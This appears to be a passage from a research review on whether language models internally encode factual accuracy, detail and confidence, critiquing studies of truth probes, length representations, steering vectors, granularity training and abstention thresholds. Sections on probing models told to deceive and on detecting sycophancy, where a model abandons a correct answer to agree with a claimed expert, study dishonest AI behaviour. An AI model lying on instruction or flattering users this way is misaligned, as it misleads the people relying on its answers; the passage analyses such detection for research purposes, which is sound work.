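A factuality constraint applies to the model's own claims, but most truth probes are trained on sentences that researchers wrote. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this difference in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* They first repeated a 2023 experiment by Azaria and Mitchell that used a small neural network as the probe. On statements made from templates, the probe's accuracy averaged .83 at layer 16 of Llama 2-7b. Some of the false statements were absurd, such as one about flying zebras. When Servedio and colleagues replaced them with falsehoods that were plausible to the model, accuracy fell to .77.

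They then asked Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b each trivia question ten times and had GPT-4o mini grade the answers. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly about half the time. On the answers to these questions, average probe accuracy was between 55% and 60% at every layer in both models, compared with 50% for chance.

The selection of questions probably explains much of the fall. Each question contributed about as many right answers as wrong ones, so recognizing subjects that the model had learned well did not improve a probe's score. A fall is what we would expect if earlier probes succeeded partly through such recognition. The selection also makes .59 a poor estimate of how well probes would do on ordinary text, where a model is nearly certain of some facts and only guessing at others. But meeting a strict accuracy target depends on the doubtful claims in between, where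 the probes did worst. Both models are old and small by current standards, and a larger one might do better.

Armstrong and colleagues also got a poor result on generated text. When they supplied the answers to science questions, their direction separated right from wrong with an AUROC of .693, against .578 for the model's own probabilities. They then had the model write five answers to each trivia question and used the direction to choose one. The chosen answer was correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's most likely answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. They attribute this to the format, because the direction came from short answers and the model wrote long ones. That is plausible, but they did not test it. They also argue that models hold more information about correctness than their outputs use, which is the unused-ingredients view. The failure on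 generated answers weakens that argument, because the extra information should have helped there.

### Recall without truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest defence of the recall reading. A model that has learned nothing about a certain Brenda Johnston may wrongly guess "Portland" when completing "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model that completes the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago" is also wrong, but its error comes from training data in which his name and Chicago often occur together. The model retrieves that association much as it would retrieve a correct fact.

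The paper contrasts this error with "Barack Obama studied in the city of Chicago", which it presents as correct. That sentence is also wrong, which shows how plausible such errors are. Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught in Chicago.

Cheang and colleagues wrote 12,293 prompts of this kind from Wikidata, a public database of facts. LLaMA-3-8B completed 3,506 correctly. To sort the errors, they blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how much the model's next-word distribution changed. If it changed more than the average for correct answers, they called the error an associated hallucination, one that depends on what the model has learned about the subject. They counted 1,406 of these and 7,381 unassociated hallucinations, which depended less on the subject.

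They then tested how well various signals separate correct answers from each type of error. The table gives AUROC.

| Signal | LLaMA, unassociated | LLaMA, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the subject's name | .91 | .65 | .81 | .57 |
| Attention from the last token to the subject | .92 | .58 | .87 | .58 |
| Activation at the last token | .93 | .69 | .92 | .63 |
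| Probability of the answer | .86 | .49 | .89 | .46 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | .87 | .48 | .84 | .52 |

Every signal detects guesses well but associated errors badly. Page views detect guesses almost as well as the probes do, even though they don't use the model's activations. A probe that scores .9 on a mixture of facts and guesses may therefore be detecting little more than how famous the subject is.

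The probe at the subject's name is part of research on factual self-awareness, which looks for a signal that predicts, before the model answers, whether it will recall the requested attribute. The probe's AUROC of .91 suggests that such a signal exists, but the AUROC falls to .65 for errors in which the model fluently recalls the wrong attribute.

The attention measure comes from *Attention Satisfies* (2024), in which Yüksekgönül and colleagues took strong attention to the entities in a question as a sign of a correct answer. They use "constraints" to mean conditions that the question places on its answer, such as being a physicist and being born in Ulm in "Which physicist was born in Ulm?" A user's demand for 90% accuracy is not a constraint in this sense, so attention to "Ulm" is no evidence of how a model handles such a demand. Cheang and colleagues also found that information flows from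 the subject's name about as strongly when the model produces an associated error as when it produces a fact. They acknowledge that their sorting method guarantees some of this similarity. But they point to a separate test, not used in the sorting, in which corrupting the activations at the subject's name or at the last token also affected facts and associated errors alike.

The difference also affects training models to refuse. When Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to decline prompts that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new prompts of that type but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also declined 29.5% of the prompts it had previously answered correctly, so in this test it was no more likely to decline when it would make an associated error than when it would answer correctly. Training directly on associated errors raised the refusal rate for them only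 to 33%.

These results don't rule out a truth signal. The scores of .69 and .63 are low but above chance. The last-token probe used only the final layer, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that correctness was easiest to read at 56–70% of the model's depth. A more serious limitation is that the probes read the model's state before it had written the answer, so they would have missed a signal that forms only after the model writes "Chicago". The probes of Poulis and colleagues do read finished statements, but none of these studies ran such a probe on the associated errors, which would be the obvious way to decide between the interpretations.

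TruthfulQA is the nearest substitute, because many of the misconceptions it targets are familiar falsehoods. Choosing answers by Llama-3.1-8B's own probabilities gave the true one on only 28.7% of the questions, while choosing them by a direction that Armstrong and colleagues computed from fifty TruthfulQA examples gave it on 80.4%. If that direction represented truth in general, one computed from other questions should also work. But a direction computed from science questions added only 5 to 13 points in the three small models on which they tried it, compared with 38 to 45 for TruthfulQA's own direction. Armstrong and colleagues say the TruthfulQA direction picks up the difference between calibrated and overconfident answers, which is often visible in the wording. A direction that merely separated phrases like "there is no evidence that" from bold assertions would do well on this benchmark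 without detecting any falsehood.

### What an instruction does to the signal

An accuracy request is an instruction, so it matters whether instructions disturb the signal, and an instruction to lie is the most extreme case. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025), models labeled statements "True" or "False" under an honest prompt, a neutral prompt, and a prompt that told them to be deceptive and answer incorrectly. On simple statements, Llama-3.1-8B labeled 97% correctly under the honest prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B dropped only from 96% to 92%, so the paper's remark that all the models readily follow deceptive instructions is too strong.

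Linear probes could predict the label that the prompt called for under all three prompts, most accurately at around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. Long and colleagues infer that the model's factual signal survives and that later layers switch the word it outputs. This does not follow, because the label required under the deceptive prompt is always the opposite of the true one, so a probe can predict it equally well from a record of the truth or of the planned answer. To tell these apart, a researcher could fit a probe under the honest prompt and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one. Its predictions should stay the same if it detects truth and reverse if it detects the planned answer.

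The study's other evidence comes from sparse autoencoder features, which differed sharply between the honest and deceptive prompts at layers 10 to 16 of Llama but were almost the same for the honest and neutral prompts. The instruction to deceive clearly changes something in those layers, but without an intervention on the activations, it is unclear whether it changes the model's representation of truth or only how the model uses it.

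Ying and colleagues ran something close to the missing transfer test. They placed true and false statements after a prompt to pretend to be a dishonest person, and counted the true statements as lies because they went against the user's request. With the labels reversed in this way, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation would score near 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about .55, so they barely separated the true statements from the false ones.

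A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that a general truth direction exists. But this probe must classify the same true sentence as honest after an ordinary prompt and as a lie after the dishonest one, so it does not track literal truth. That is a drawback for an accuracy constraint, because the user wants correct statements whatever role the model is playing.

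Probes trained on ordinary statements were also close to chance at detecting sycophancy, in which a model gives up its answer to agree with the user. The researchers recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again, posing as a user who had a relevant doctorate and preferred another option. The probes scored .62 on Llama-3.3-70B and .74 on the same model before chat training. The researchers counted departing from the earlier answer as lying, but that answer may have been wrong, and deferring to an expert on their own subject is not obviously dishonest.

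Milder instructions also change the signal. Poulis and colleagues compared statements presented alone with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were nearly at right angles in some layers, and in those layers probes trained on the bare statements lost much of their accuracy when the question was added. But the question helped some probes to transfer. One trained on two-step sums transferred only weakly to simple facts presented alone, but scored .96 when the question came first. So a truth direction found in plain text may not be the right one to look for when a user asks for 90% accuracy. A researcher would have to fit and test probes on prompts that contain such requests, at several values of c.

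### Which demands each signal could meet

A signal of recall would be enough for a user who wants the model to leave out guesses. It would not be enough for a high accuracy target. In the sample of Cheang and colleagues, LLaMA answered 29% of the prompts correctly. Suppose that a perfect recall signal removed every unassociated error and kept everything else. The accuracy of the remaining answers would be

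3,506 ÷ (3,506 + 1,406) = .71

The model could then meet a request for .7 accuracy but not one for .8 or .9. A stricter cut-off on the same signal would not help much, because it would remove facts and associated errors together.

The weak extra information in the last-token probe would help raise accuracy, but the model would have to withhold some correct answers. If the probe's scores for facts and for associated errors follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of .69 would let the model reach an accuracy of .8 while keeping about 70% of its correct answers. To reach .9, it could keep only about 15% of them. These figures come from one 8B model completing short prompts, and a better model should make fewer errors of both types. But the accuracy ceiling for recall alone would rise only if associated errors became rarer relative to correct answers.

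A graded truth signal could in principle support both a threshold for each claim and a required share of true claims across the whole answer. AUROC cannot show that a model has such a signal, because it measures only how well a probe ranks true claims above false ones. A probe could rank them perfectly with scores that all round to .99. To support an instruction like "only what you are 90% sure of", the signal must also match how often claims are true. Whether the model's stated confidence does so is a separate question.

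Even a good truth signal would miss some errors. A falsehood that nearly all the training text repeats would look like any other fact, and so would a statement that was true when the model was trained but is now out of date. Whether the signal tracks truth or familiarity, it may be unreliable for claims that require counting, because the probes transferred poorly to them.

The readings also predict different patterns of accuracy across subjects. Among the least-viewed people and places in the same sample, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were guesses. Among the most-viewed, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. A model that relied on recall alone would improve from 52% to about 79% accuracy on famous subjects. On obscure ones it would improve from 5% to about 83%, by saying almost nothing about them. If a trained model reached 90% on biographies of famous people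 while still giving long answers, that would be hard to explain by recall.

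## Whether detail is encoded apart from length and from accuracy

A model can give more detail by adding facts, which makes the answer longer, or by stating the same facts more precisely, which may not. Length is easier to study than detail because a program can count tokens. If a model controls length separately from content, a researcher looking for an accuracy constraint can hold length fixed while varying the requested accuracy. Otherwise, an edit that seems to make answers more accurate may only make them shorter.

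### A count of the tokens written so far

*Length Representations in Large Language Models* (Moon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) looked for representations of length in a sentence-compression task, where the model shortens a sentence by leaving out its less important words. The study used three prompts. The plain prompt asked only for the shorter sentence. The length prompt also gave the number of tokens to delete. The priming prompt added the length of the original sentence and the number of tokens to keep.

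At each token the model wrote, they recorded activations from several points in every layer. They then trained a small neural network to predict n, the number of tokens written so far, and measured its success by

R² = 1 − Σ(n − n̂)² ÷ Σ(n − n̄)²

where n̂ is the prediction and n̄ is the average of n. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. The best results came from the output of the attention heads in the second layer, where R² was mostly between .94 and .99 across models from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. For a twenty-token summary, .99 corresponds to a typical error of a little over half a token.

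Moon and colleagues call this a length representation, but the network predicts how many tokens the model has written, whereas a length constraint concerns how many the user asked for. A transformer has to track word order to process text, so a researcher could probably read n from a model that ignored every request about length. The task may also make n easier to predict, because a compressed sentence mostly keeps the order of the original, so its words show roughly how far the model has got.

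Stating the requested length in the prompt did not reliably help the network, as it should have if the network had picked up that length. With the priming prompt instead of the plain one, R² rose from .95 to .99 in Llama-2-7B but fell from .99 to .97 in Llama-2-70B and from .96 to .73 in Phi-3.5-mini.

To stop after L tokens, a model needs some record of both L and the number of tokens written so far, n, or a single record of the difference. A researcher could look for L by predicting it from activations at a fixed token, say the fifth, so that n is the same in every example. Moon and colleagues report no such test. A researcher looking for the requested accuracy level, c, could similarly mistake a record of how many facts the model has stated for a record of c.

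### Editing the count

The attention output in the second layer of Llama-2-13B is a vector of 5,120 numbers, or units. Moon and colleagues fitted a separate regression to each unit, before and after fine-tuning the model on the compression task.

| Prompt | Best unit, before | Average of top 30, before | Best unit, after | Average of top 30, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | .11 | .06 | .42 | .19 |
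| Length | .14 | .05 | .39 | .20 |
| Priming | .38 | .08 | .40 | .21 |

Before fine-tuning, the count was spread thinly over many units. Fine-tuning concentrated it, and the three units that had best predicted n under the priming prompt became the best three predictors under every prompt. They tracked n even when the prompt gave no target, as we would expect of a counter. Moon and colleagues describe the units as more active under specific prompts, but R² measures only how closely a unit's values follow n, not how large they are.

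They then multiplied the best units by factors from −10 to 10 while the model wrote. Negative factors produced longer summaries and positive factors shorter ones. The effect was most consistent under the priming prompt, where changing a single unit was enough to change the length. With the other two prompts, positive factors did not shorten the summaries until after fine-tuning. Multiplying the units that predicted n worst changed almost nothing.

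This is better evidence than the regression, because it shows that the units affect when the model stops. The simplest explanation is that multiplying a counter by ten gives the later layers a signal that normally appears near the end of a summary, while reversing its sign does the opposite. If so, the edit changes the count but not the requested length. The comparison with the worst units is also weaker than it looks, because their values may be so small that multiplying them by ten would do little, whatever they represent. Random units with values of similar size would have been a better control.

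In models with grouped-query attention, where several heads share the same keys and values, scaling the best units had little effect before fine-tuning but worked afterwards. The count was already readable before fine-tuning, with an R² of about .98 in Llama-3-8B. The unused-ingredients view predicts this pattern, in which a signal is readable throughout but affects behavior only after training. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning concentrated the count in a few units, as it did in Llama-2-13B, so scaling those units altered more of the signal than before. Editing the whole direction along which activations vary with n would help to distinguish between these explanations.

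### Whether shorter summaries lost information

Moon and colleagues conclude that length is partly separate from meaning, because they could change the length "without losing informativeness". One of their measures was Rouge-L, which scores a summary by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with a reference summary. They acknowledge that a summary closer to the reference in length tends to score higher. An edit that only corrects the length can therefore raise the score.

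Moon and colleagues also had people rate 100 summaries in each setting from 1 to 5. Multiplying the units by 10 lowered the average rating for informativeness from 3.70 to 3.63 before fine-tuning, and from 3.31 to 3.19 afterwards. These losses are small, but the raters barely distinguished between summaries, and rated the reference summaries slightly below the unedited output. Moon and colleagues attribute the losses to an inherent trade-off between conciseness and informativeness, which is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim.

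The task also cannot show whether the model encodes length separately from accuracy. Everything the summary needs is in the original sentence, so the model doesn't have to recall any facts. A longer biography requires the model to recall more facts, each of which may be wrong. Moon and colleagues found that the same units also affected length in translation and in writing the last sentence of a story, but neither task tests factual recall.

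### A direction for brevity

An earlier study covered longer and more varied answers. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, took a set of ordinary requests and added an instruction such as "The answer should be brief" to each. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt and computed

v = average over requests of [h(request with instruction) − h(request alone)]

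They scaled v to length one to get a direction u, then added a multiple αu to the residual stream at every token position in one layer. They computed a verbosity vector in the same way, from instructions such as "Provide a long answer".

Steering Phi-3 more strongly with the conciseness vector (a larger α) made its answers shorter, even when the prompt did not mention length. Its answer to a request for a movie plot shrank from 324 words without steering to 203 at α = 10, 81 at α = 20 and 23 at α = 40. When the prompt set a maximum of one, two, three, four or five sentences, steering made the model stay within the limit more often in every case.

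The improvement does not show that the vector contains n, because any push towards brevity makes an answer more likely to stay under a maximum. Short biographies are likewise more likely to satisfy any accuracy target. Stolfo and colleagues also report positive results for exact lengths, but they computed general vectors for conciseness and verbosity because a separate vector for every possible length seemed impractical. A researcher can use the conciseness vector to shorten answers by degrees, but must still find the right value of α for each target.

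The movie plot also shows that the vector changes more than length. The unsteered version begins with an artist named Alex in the city of New Haven. The 23-word version is about "a young girl" who saves "her village". It keeps the dream, the fight and the superpower that the user requested, but has no names. This is only one example, but we should expect it from the method, because the vector captures whatever tends to change when a prompt asks for brevity, and brief writing often leaves out names and places.

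*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of steering vectors in general. The researchers argue that a difference of averages often combines several concepts of meaning and style, which makes its effects hard to predict. They instead keep the difference for each pair of examples and train a sparse autoencoder on those differences to find the separate components. Across two models and two datasets, steering with these components had distinguishable effects. Applying the method to the conciseness vector could show whether it contains a component that changes length alone.

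*Steering Under Compression* (2026) describes another such vector, for the length of a model's reasoning, built from verbose and terse versions of the same prompts. It measures the vector's effect by the median number of tokens, excluding failed responses and counting them separately. Excluding them is sensible because steering towards verbosity can cause more failures, and failed responses can be unusually long. But a token count cannot show whether the successful responses contain more information or just more words, so neither study settles whether length can vary while content stays fixed.

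Since later facts in a biography tend to be less accurate, brevity alone would probably raise accuracy. In the earlier example of ten facts, stopping after the five most certain raises the expected accuracy from .716 to .932. A conciseness vector is therefore a useful baseline for any direction that is supposed to control accuracy. Such a direction should make answers more accurate than the conciseness vector does at the same length.

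### Granularity and length

A model can also make an answer safer by making it less specific, which does not necessarily make it shorter. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of granularity on which lower scores mean finer descriptions. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, "Tony Hawk was born in California" scores 40, and the longest of the three, "Tony Hawk was born in the United States", scores 55.

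Granuscore relies on a model that places general concepts near the center of a space and specific ones further out. It combines a phrase's distance from the center with comparisons to 999 fixed reference entities. Ellinger and colleagues tested it on GRANOLA-EQ, a question-answering dataset with answers ordered from fine to coarse. Granuscore put pairs of answers to the same question in the right order 89% of the time, while word count did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

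They also distinguish granularity from the specificity of a whole sentence. "The skateboarder won the competition" becomes more specific if the writer adds "and set a new record", but "the skateboarder" is as coarse as before. Human ratings of specificity correlate with length, at between .45 and .68 in four kinds of text. Adding Granuscore to length improved predictions of these ratings in all four, most of all for tweets, where the share of deviance explained (a measure of variation) rose from .24 to .36. A user who asks for detail may want finer granularity or greater sentence specificity, so a researcher has to decide which one the prompt should request.

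Length and granularity are more closely related in the answers that models write. In a later study, *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) had two people judge which of two answers was finer-grained. Word count agreed with their judgments better than Granuscore did, with a Cohen's kappa of .38 against .26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Combining the two measures raised kappa to .48. The near-chance result for word count on GRANOLA-EQ shows that granularity can vary independently of length, but in ordinary answers extra words often express finer distinctions.

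### Training a model to choose its granularity

Ellinger and Groh wanted models to give answers as specific as their knowledge allowed. They asked four models for the dates and places of birth and death of well-known people, and sampled 20 answers to each question. The training target was the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers supported. For example, Gemma 4 31B had said that the film director David Lean died on 20 April 1991, but the actual date was 16 April. All 20 samples agreed on the month, so the target was April 1991. If no value at any level had enough support among the usable answers, the target was "I don't know".

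A model's samples can agree on a wrong answer. All 20 of Gemma's samples gave 1898 as the birth year of the chemist Harold Urey, who was born in 1893, and the trained model repeated the error. Cheang and colleagues found the same difficulty with falsehoods that a model recalls fluently. A coarser answer helps only if it is coarse enough to include the truth.

To score the answers, Ellinger and Groh measured how far each one narrows down the possibilities. For dates, they started from a window of 1,000 years and defined the information gain of an answer that covers w years as

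G(w) = log(1,000 ÷ w) ÷ log(1,000 ÷ (1/365))

The denominator is the gain from an exact day, so G is 1 for a day. G is .54 for a year and log(100) ÷ log(365,000) = .36 for a decade, which leaves 10 possible years. A correct answer scores G, an answer such as "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −1 however coarse it is.

This utility implies a confidence threshold for each level. If the model is correct with probability p, its expected utility is

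p · G − (1 − p)

An exact day is better than no answer when p is above .5, a year when p is above .65, and a decade when p is above .74. Coarser answers need more confidence because they have lower utility when they are right. A model that is 60% sure of the day and 90% sure of the year should give the year, for an expected utility of .39 against .20. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 9 would raise the threshold for a day to .9. The penalty could therefore serve as a requested confidence level, but Ellinger and Groh kept it fixed. They also used the same 80% agreement rule for every training question about dates and places. For a small set of added questions from GRANOLA-EQ, they used a different fixed rule, which required the model to rank a supplied answer above 20 alternatives. Neither rule varied with the prompt, so the models did not practice following a standard chosen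 by the user.

They compared the trained models with the original models and with a fixed limit on detail, under which a program coarsens every answer more detailed than a set level. They chose the best limit after seeing the test results, which makes it harder for the trained models to beat. The table gives average utility multiplied by 100.

| Model | Dates: original | Dates: best limit | Dates: trained | Places: original | Places: best limit | Places: trained |
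|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 | −34.1 | −7.8 | 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 | −12.0 | −4.0 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 | −19.3 | −7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 16.5 |

All three smaller models improved on the originals for both dates and places. Their advantage over the best limit is statistically clear in only three of the six comparisons: Ministral on dates, and LFM and Qwen on places. Gemma improved on dates but did clearly worse than the limit, and its small loss on places could be chance.

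Some of the gains may have little to do with granularity, because the trained models could also decline to answer. With no penalty for errors, average utility on places fell in all four models, from 43.9 to 11.1 for Ministral. The trained models gave a smaller amount of correct information about places, and the three smaller models had higher utility when errors were penalized because they made fewer mistakes.

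Three other datasets give better evidence that the models adapt their granularity. Ellinger and Groh measured the original model's confidence by the average log-probability of its answer tokens. In every model and dataset, the trained model was more likely to coarsen the least confident quarter of answers than the most confident quarter, with odds 1.3 to 11.3 times as high. The odds ratios stayed above one after they adjusted for the length and granularity of the original answers, though some results on TruthfulQA were no longer clear.

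So these models had learned to do more than give vague answers to everything. But a signal of how well the model recalls a subject would be enough to produce this pattern, since models are usually less confident about obscure subjects, and a model could learn to give less specific answers about names it has rarely seen.

The results for Gemma also show that coarser answers at low confidence are not always an improvement. After training, its accuracy on question types absent from its training rose from 25% to 36%, but an automatic comparison of correctness and granularity favored the original model's answers. In most cases where the original was favored, it had declined to answer and the trained model had answered incorrectly.

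### Raising detail and accuracy together

In *InFact*, Cohen and colleagues found that training models to give more detail need not make them less accurate, as it would if models had to trade accuracy for detail at a fixed rate. They first trained models on questions with several correct answers, ranked by how informative they were. When a model gave a correct answer that wasn't the most informative, they trained it on an answer one level more informative. When it gave a wrong answer, they trained it to say that it didn't know. In a second stage, the reward was 1/√j for a correct answer at level j, with level 1 the most informative, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for an error.

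On GRANOLA-EQ, Llama-3.1-8B's informativeness score rose from 53.4 to 64.2 and its accuracy from 61.1% to 74.8%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 53.5% to 70.1%. But it also answered fewer questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell to 47.2%. For every 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
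|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 535 | 465 | 0 |
| After training | 472 | 201 | 327 |

The model avoided 264 errors but lost 63 correct answers. That is a good trade-off for most purposes, but the paper goes too far in claiming to improve both qualities without one. The trained model did better than a simple filter that rejected answers whose first token had a low probability, both in accuracy on the questions answered and in the share of all questions answered correctly. The filter reached 61.6% on the first measure and only 39.5% on the second.

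Training could improve both accuracy and detail, plausibly because the original model guessed where it should have declined to answer and gave coarse answers where it had the information for finer ones. Once a model makes the best use of its information, adding detail should again reduce accuracy, because a finer statement can never be more probable than the coarser one it implies.

The finding is evidence against the model having a single internal setting that makes all its answers either detailed and risky or coarse and safe. It does not rule out a single setting that varies with the model's confidence on each question.

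The training may also have taught the model to confuse detail with length. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 errors and found that in 13% of them the trained model's answer was much longer than the original's. They suspect the model had learned to treat longer answers as more informative. The training data would encourage this, since two thirds of the questions came from datasets in which the most informative answer is a complete list.

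### Looking for granularity in the activations

Neither Ellinger and Groh nor Cohen and colleagues examined activations. Selective abstraction, the method in Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv's *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, splits a response the model has already written into claims and replaces poorly supported ones with less specific versions. This does not require the model to have an internal setting for level of detail. Length therefore remains the best-studied proxy for detail in the activations.

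Length is a poor stand-in for detail. If a model asked to be accurate writes "the 1870s" instead of "14 March 1879", its answer is much less likely to be wrong but only one word shorter, so a measure based on length would record almost no change. It would also count padding as extra detail.

Researchers could look for granularity with the method of Stolfo and colleagues, using better-matched prompts. One version of a question would ask for the day and the other for the decade, with expected answers of about the same length. The researchers would take activations before the answer begins, because the words of a date reveal its granularity. The questions should concern people whose dates the model reliably gets right. Otherwise the model may give a decade because its confidence in the day is low, and the resulting direction would mix the requested granularity with the model's confidence.

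## Whether a requested level of accuracy is registered and acted on

To obey "answer only if you are 85% sure", a model has to register the number and let it affect whether it answers. Most of the evidence on this comes from short questions, where the model either answers or abstains. These questions largely avoid the problem of length and granularity because the model has only one claim to make or withhold.

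### The threshold rule

Suppose the user sets a threshold t and the model's answer has probability p of being correct. A correct answer scores 1 − t, an error scores −t, and abstaining scores 0. The expected score for answering is

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

so answering is better than abstaining exactly when p is above t. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use this score and give the case of t = .85, where a correct answer earns .15 and an error costs .85. An answer with p = .9 is then worth .05 on average, and one with p = .8 is worth −.05. Twenty answers break even if 17 are right and three are wrong, which is 85%.

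Multiplying all three scores by the same positive number does not change the rule. Dividing them by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer and −t/(1 − t) for an error, so at t = .85 one error cancels about 5.7 correct answers.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea of stating a confidence target in the prompt to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025). Kalai and colleagues argued that common training objectives reward guessing. If errors and abstentions both score zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

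He and colleagues count a model as successful if at least a fraction t of the answers it gives are correct. A model that follows the threshold rule with accurate probabilities will meet this target, because the average of numbers above t is also above t. But the score also penalizes some less certain answers that their definition would allow.

### Confidence and abstention without a stated threshold

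Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models already use their confidence in this way. They converted 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, to multiple choice and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The experiment had four phases:

- In phase 1, the model had to choose one of four options. Its confidence was the probability it gave to that option, rescaled to match accuracy on a separate set of questions.
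- In phase 2, it could also choose a fifth option, which meant abstaining.
- In phase 3, the researchers steered Gemma's activations while it answered the phase 2 prompt.
- In phase 4, the prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold.

GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in phase 1. In phase 2 it abstained on 56.6% of them and was right on 69.1% of the rest. It abstained more often on questions where its phase 1 confidence had been low. Kumaran and colleagues modeled this with a logistic regression:

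Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ · confidence + β₂ · difficulty)

Difficulty here is the share of correct answers GPT-4o gave over 20 runs with the options in different orders. In a fuller statistical model, confidence had about ten times the effect of difficulty, how easily a search could find relevant text, or the question's topic and wording. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, which Kumaran and colleagues call its implicit threshold. The threshold was 74% for DeepSeek, 67% for Qwen and 38% for Gemma.

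The 77% threshold depends on the choice of regression. The paper's coefficients for a regression on confidence alone, 2.746 and −4.871, put the point of 50% abstention at 56% confidence. GPT-4o's abstention also declines gradually, falling from 80% to 20% only as confidence rises by more than 50 percentage points. The prompt encouraged caution with a false warning that some questions might have no correct option and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". The four models are also a selected group, because Kumaran and colleagues left out Llama 3.1 70B after it abstained on only 4% of the questions.

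### Steering confidence

To test whether confidence affects abstention rather than merely correlating with it, Kumaran and colleagues intervened on Gemma's activations. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it only slightly preferred its answer. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations at the last token of the prompt as a confidence vector.

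They then added the vector to the residual stream, or subtracted it, on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of these without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence. Between these two extremes, its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%. If steering did not change the answers themselves, the extra answers Gemma gave at the high-confidence extreme were right about 51% of the time. The vector therefore strongly affected how often Gemma answered, but only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones.

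Steering could work by changing the model's confidence or by changing how much confidence it needs before it answers. A mediation analysis, which divides an effect between possible routes, attributed 67.1% of the effect to confidence and 26.2% to the decision rule. These shares are less informative than they appear because the measure of confidence included the probability of the abstention option. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so a large enough shift in this measure is itself a change from abstaining to answering. The vector has a similar flaw because the questions used to build it differed in how close Gemma came to abstaining. A vector from phase 1, where abstaining was impossible, would have been a cleaner test of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues chose phase 2 because they wanted the representation that the model uses when it decides.

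The steering experiment also provides no evidence about how the model uses a requested threshold, because the phase 2 prompt contains no number. In the comparison between p and t, the experiment changed only p.

### Stated thresholds

In phase 4, the prompt instructed the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 without writing the number down, then to answer if the rating was above T% and abstain by choosing the fifth option if it was below. T ranged from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. All four models abstained more as T rose, and their phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions they answered. For GPT-4o, the threshold and confidence had effects of about equal size.

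The table compares the fitted curves with a model that follows the rule exactly. The last column is calculated from the steepness of each curve.

| Model | Points of threshold offset by one point of confidence | Threshold at which it answers half the time when 80% confident | Rise in threshold that takes abstention from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 1 | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46 | 86 |
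| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67 | 81 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76 | 109 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .66 | 54 | 46 |

GPT-4o is far too cautious at moderate confidence. Even at a threshold of 0, when it should always answer, it would abstain on more than half of the questions where it is 50% confident, according to its curve. DeepSeek comes closest to the rule in the first two columns, but its abstention rate changes so gradually that raising the threshold from 0 to 100 would not take it from 20% to 80%. Raising the stated threshold also improved accuracy only slightly. Each 10-point increase raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered by about 1.1 points.

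Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the threshold affects the decision whether to abstain but leaves the underlying confidence essentially unchanged. They base this on the finding that phase 1 confidence predicts abstention at every threshold. But they measured that confidence before any threshold appeared in the prompt, so it cannot show whether the threshold later altered it. They did not look for a representation of the threshold in the activations.

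Gemma needed a different prompt from GPT-4o. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of these made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions, and the researchers used the one that made it abstain on all of them. Choosing the prompt this way favors high abstention at the 100% threshold, but it does not guarantee the gradual rise they found at lower thresholds. Gemma's row in the table therefore describes one successful wording, and a paraphrase with the same meaning can nearly remove the effect.

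### Penalties that models ignore
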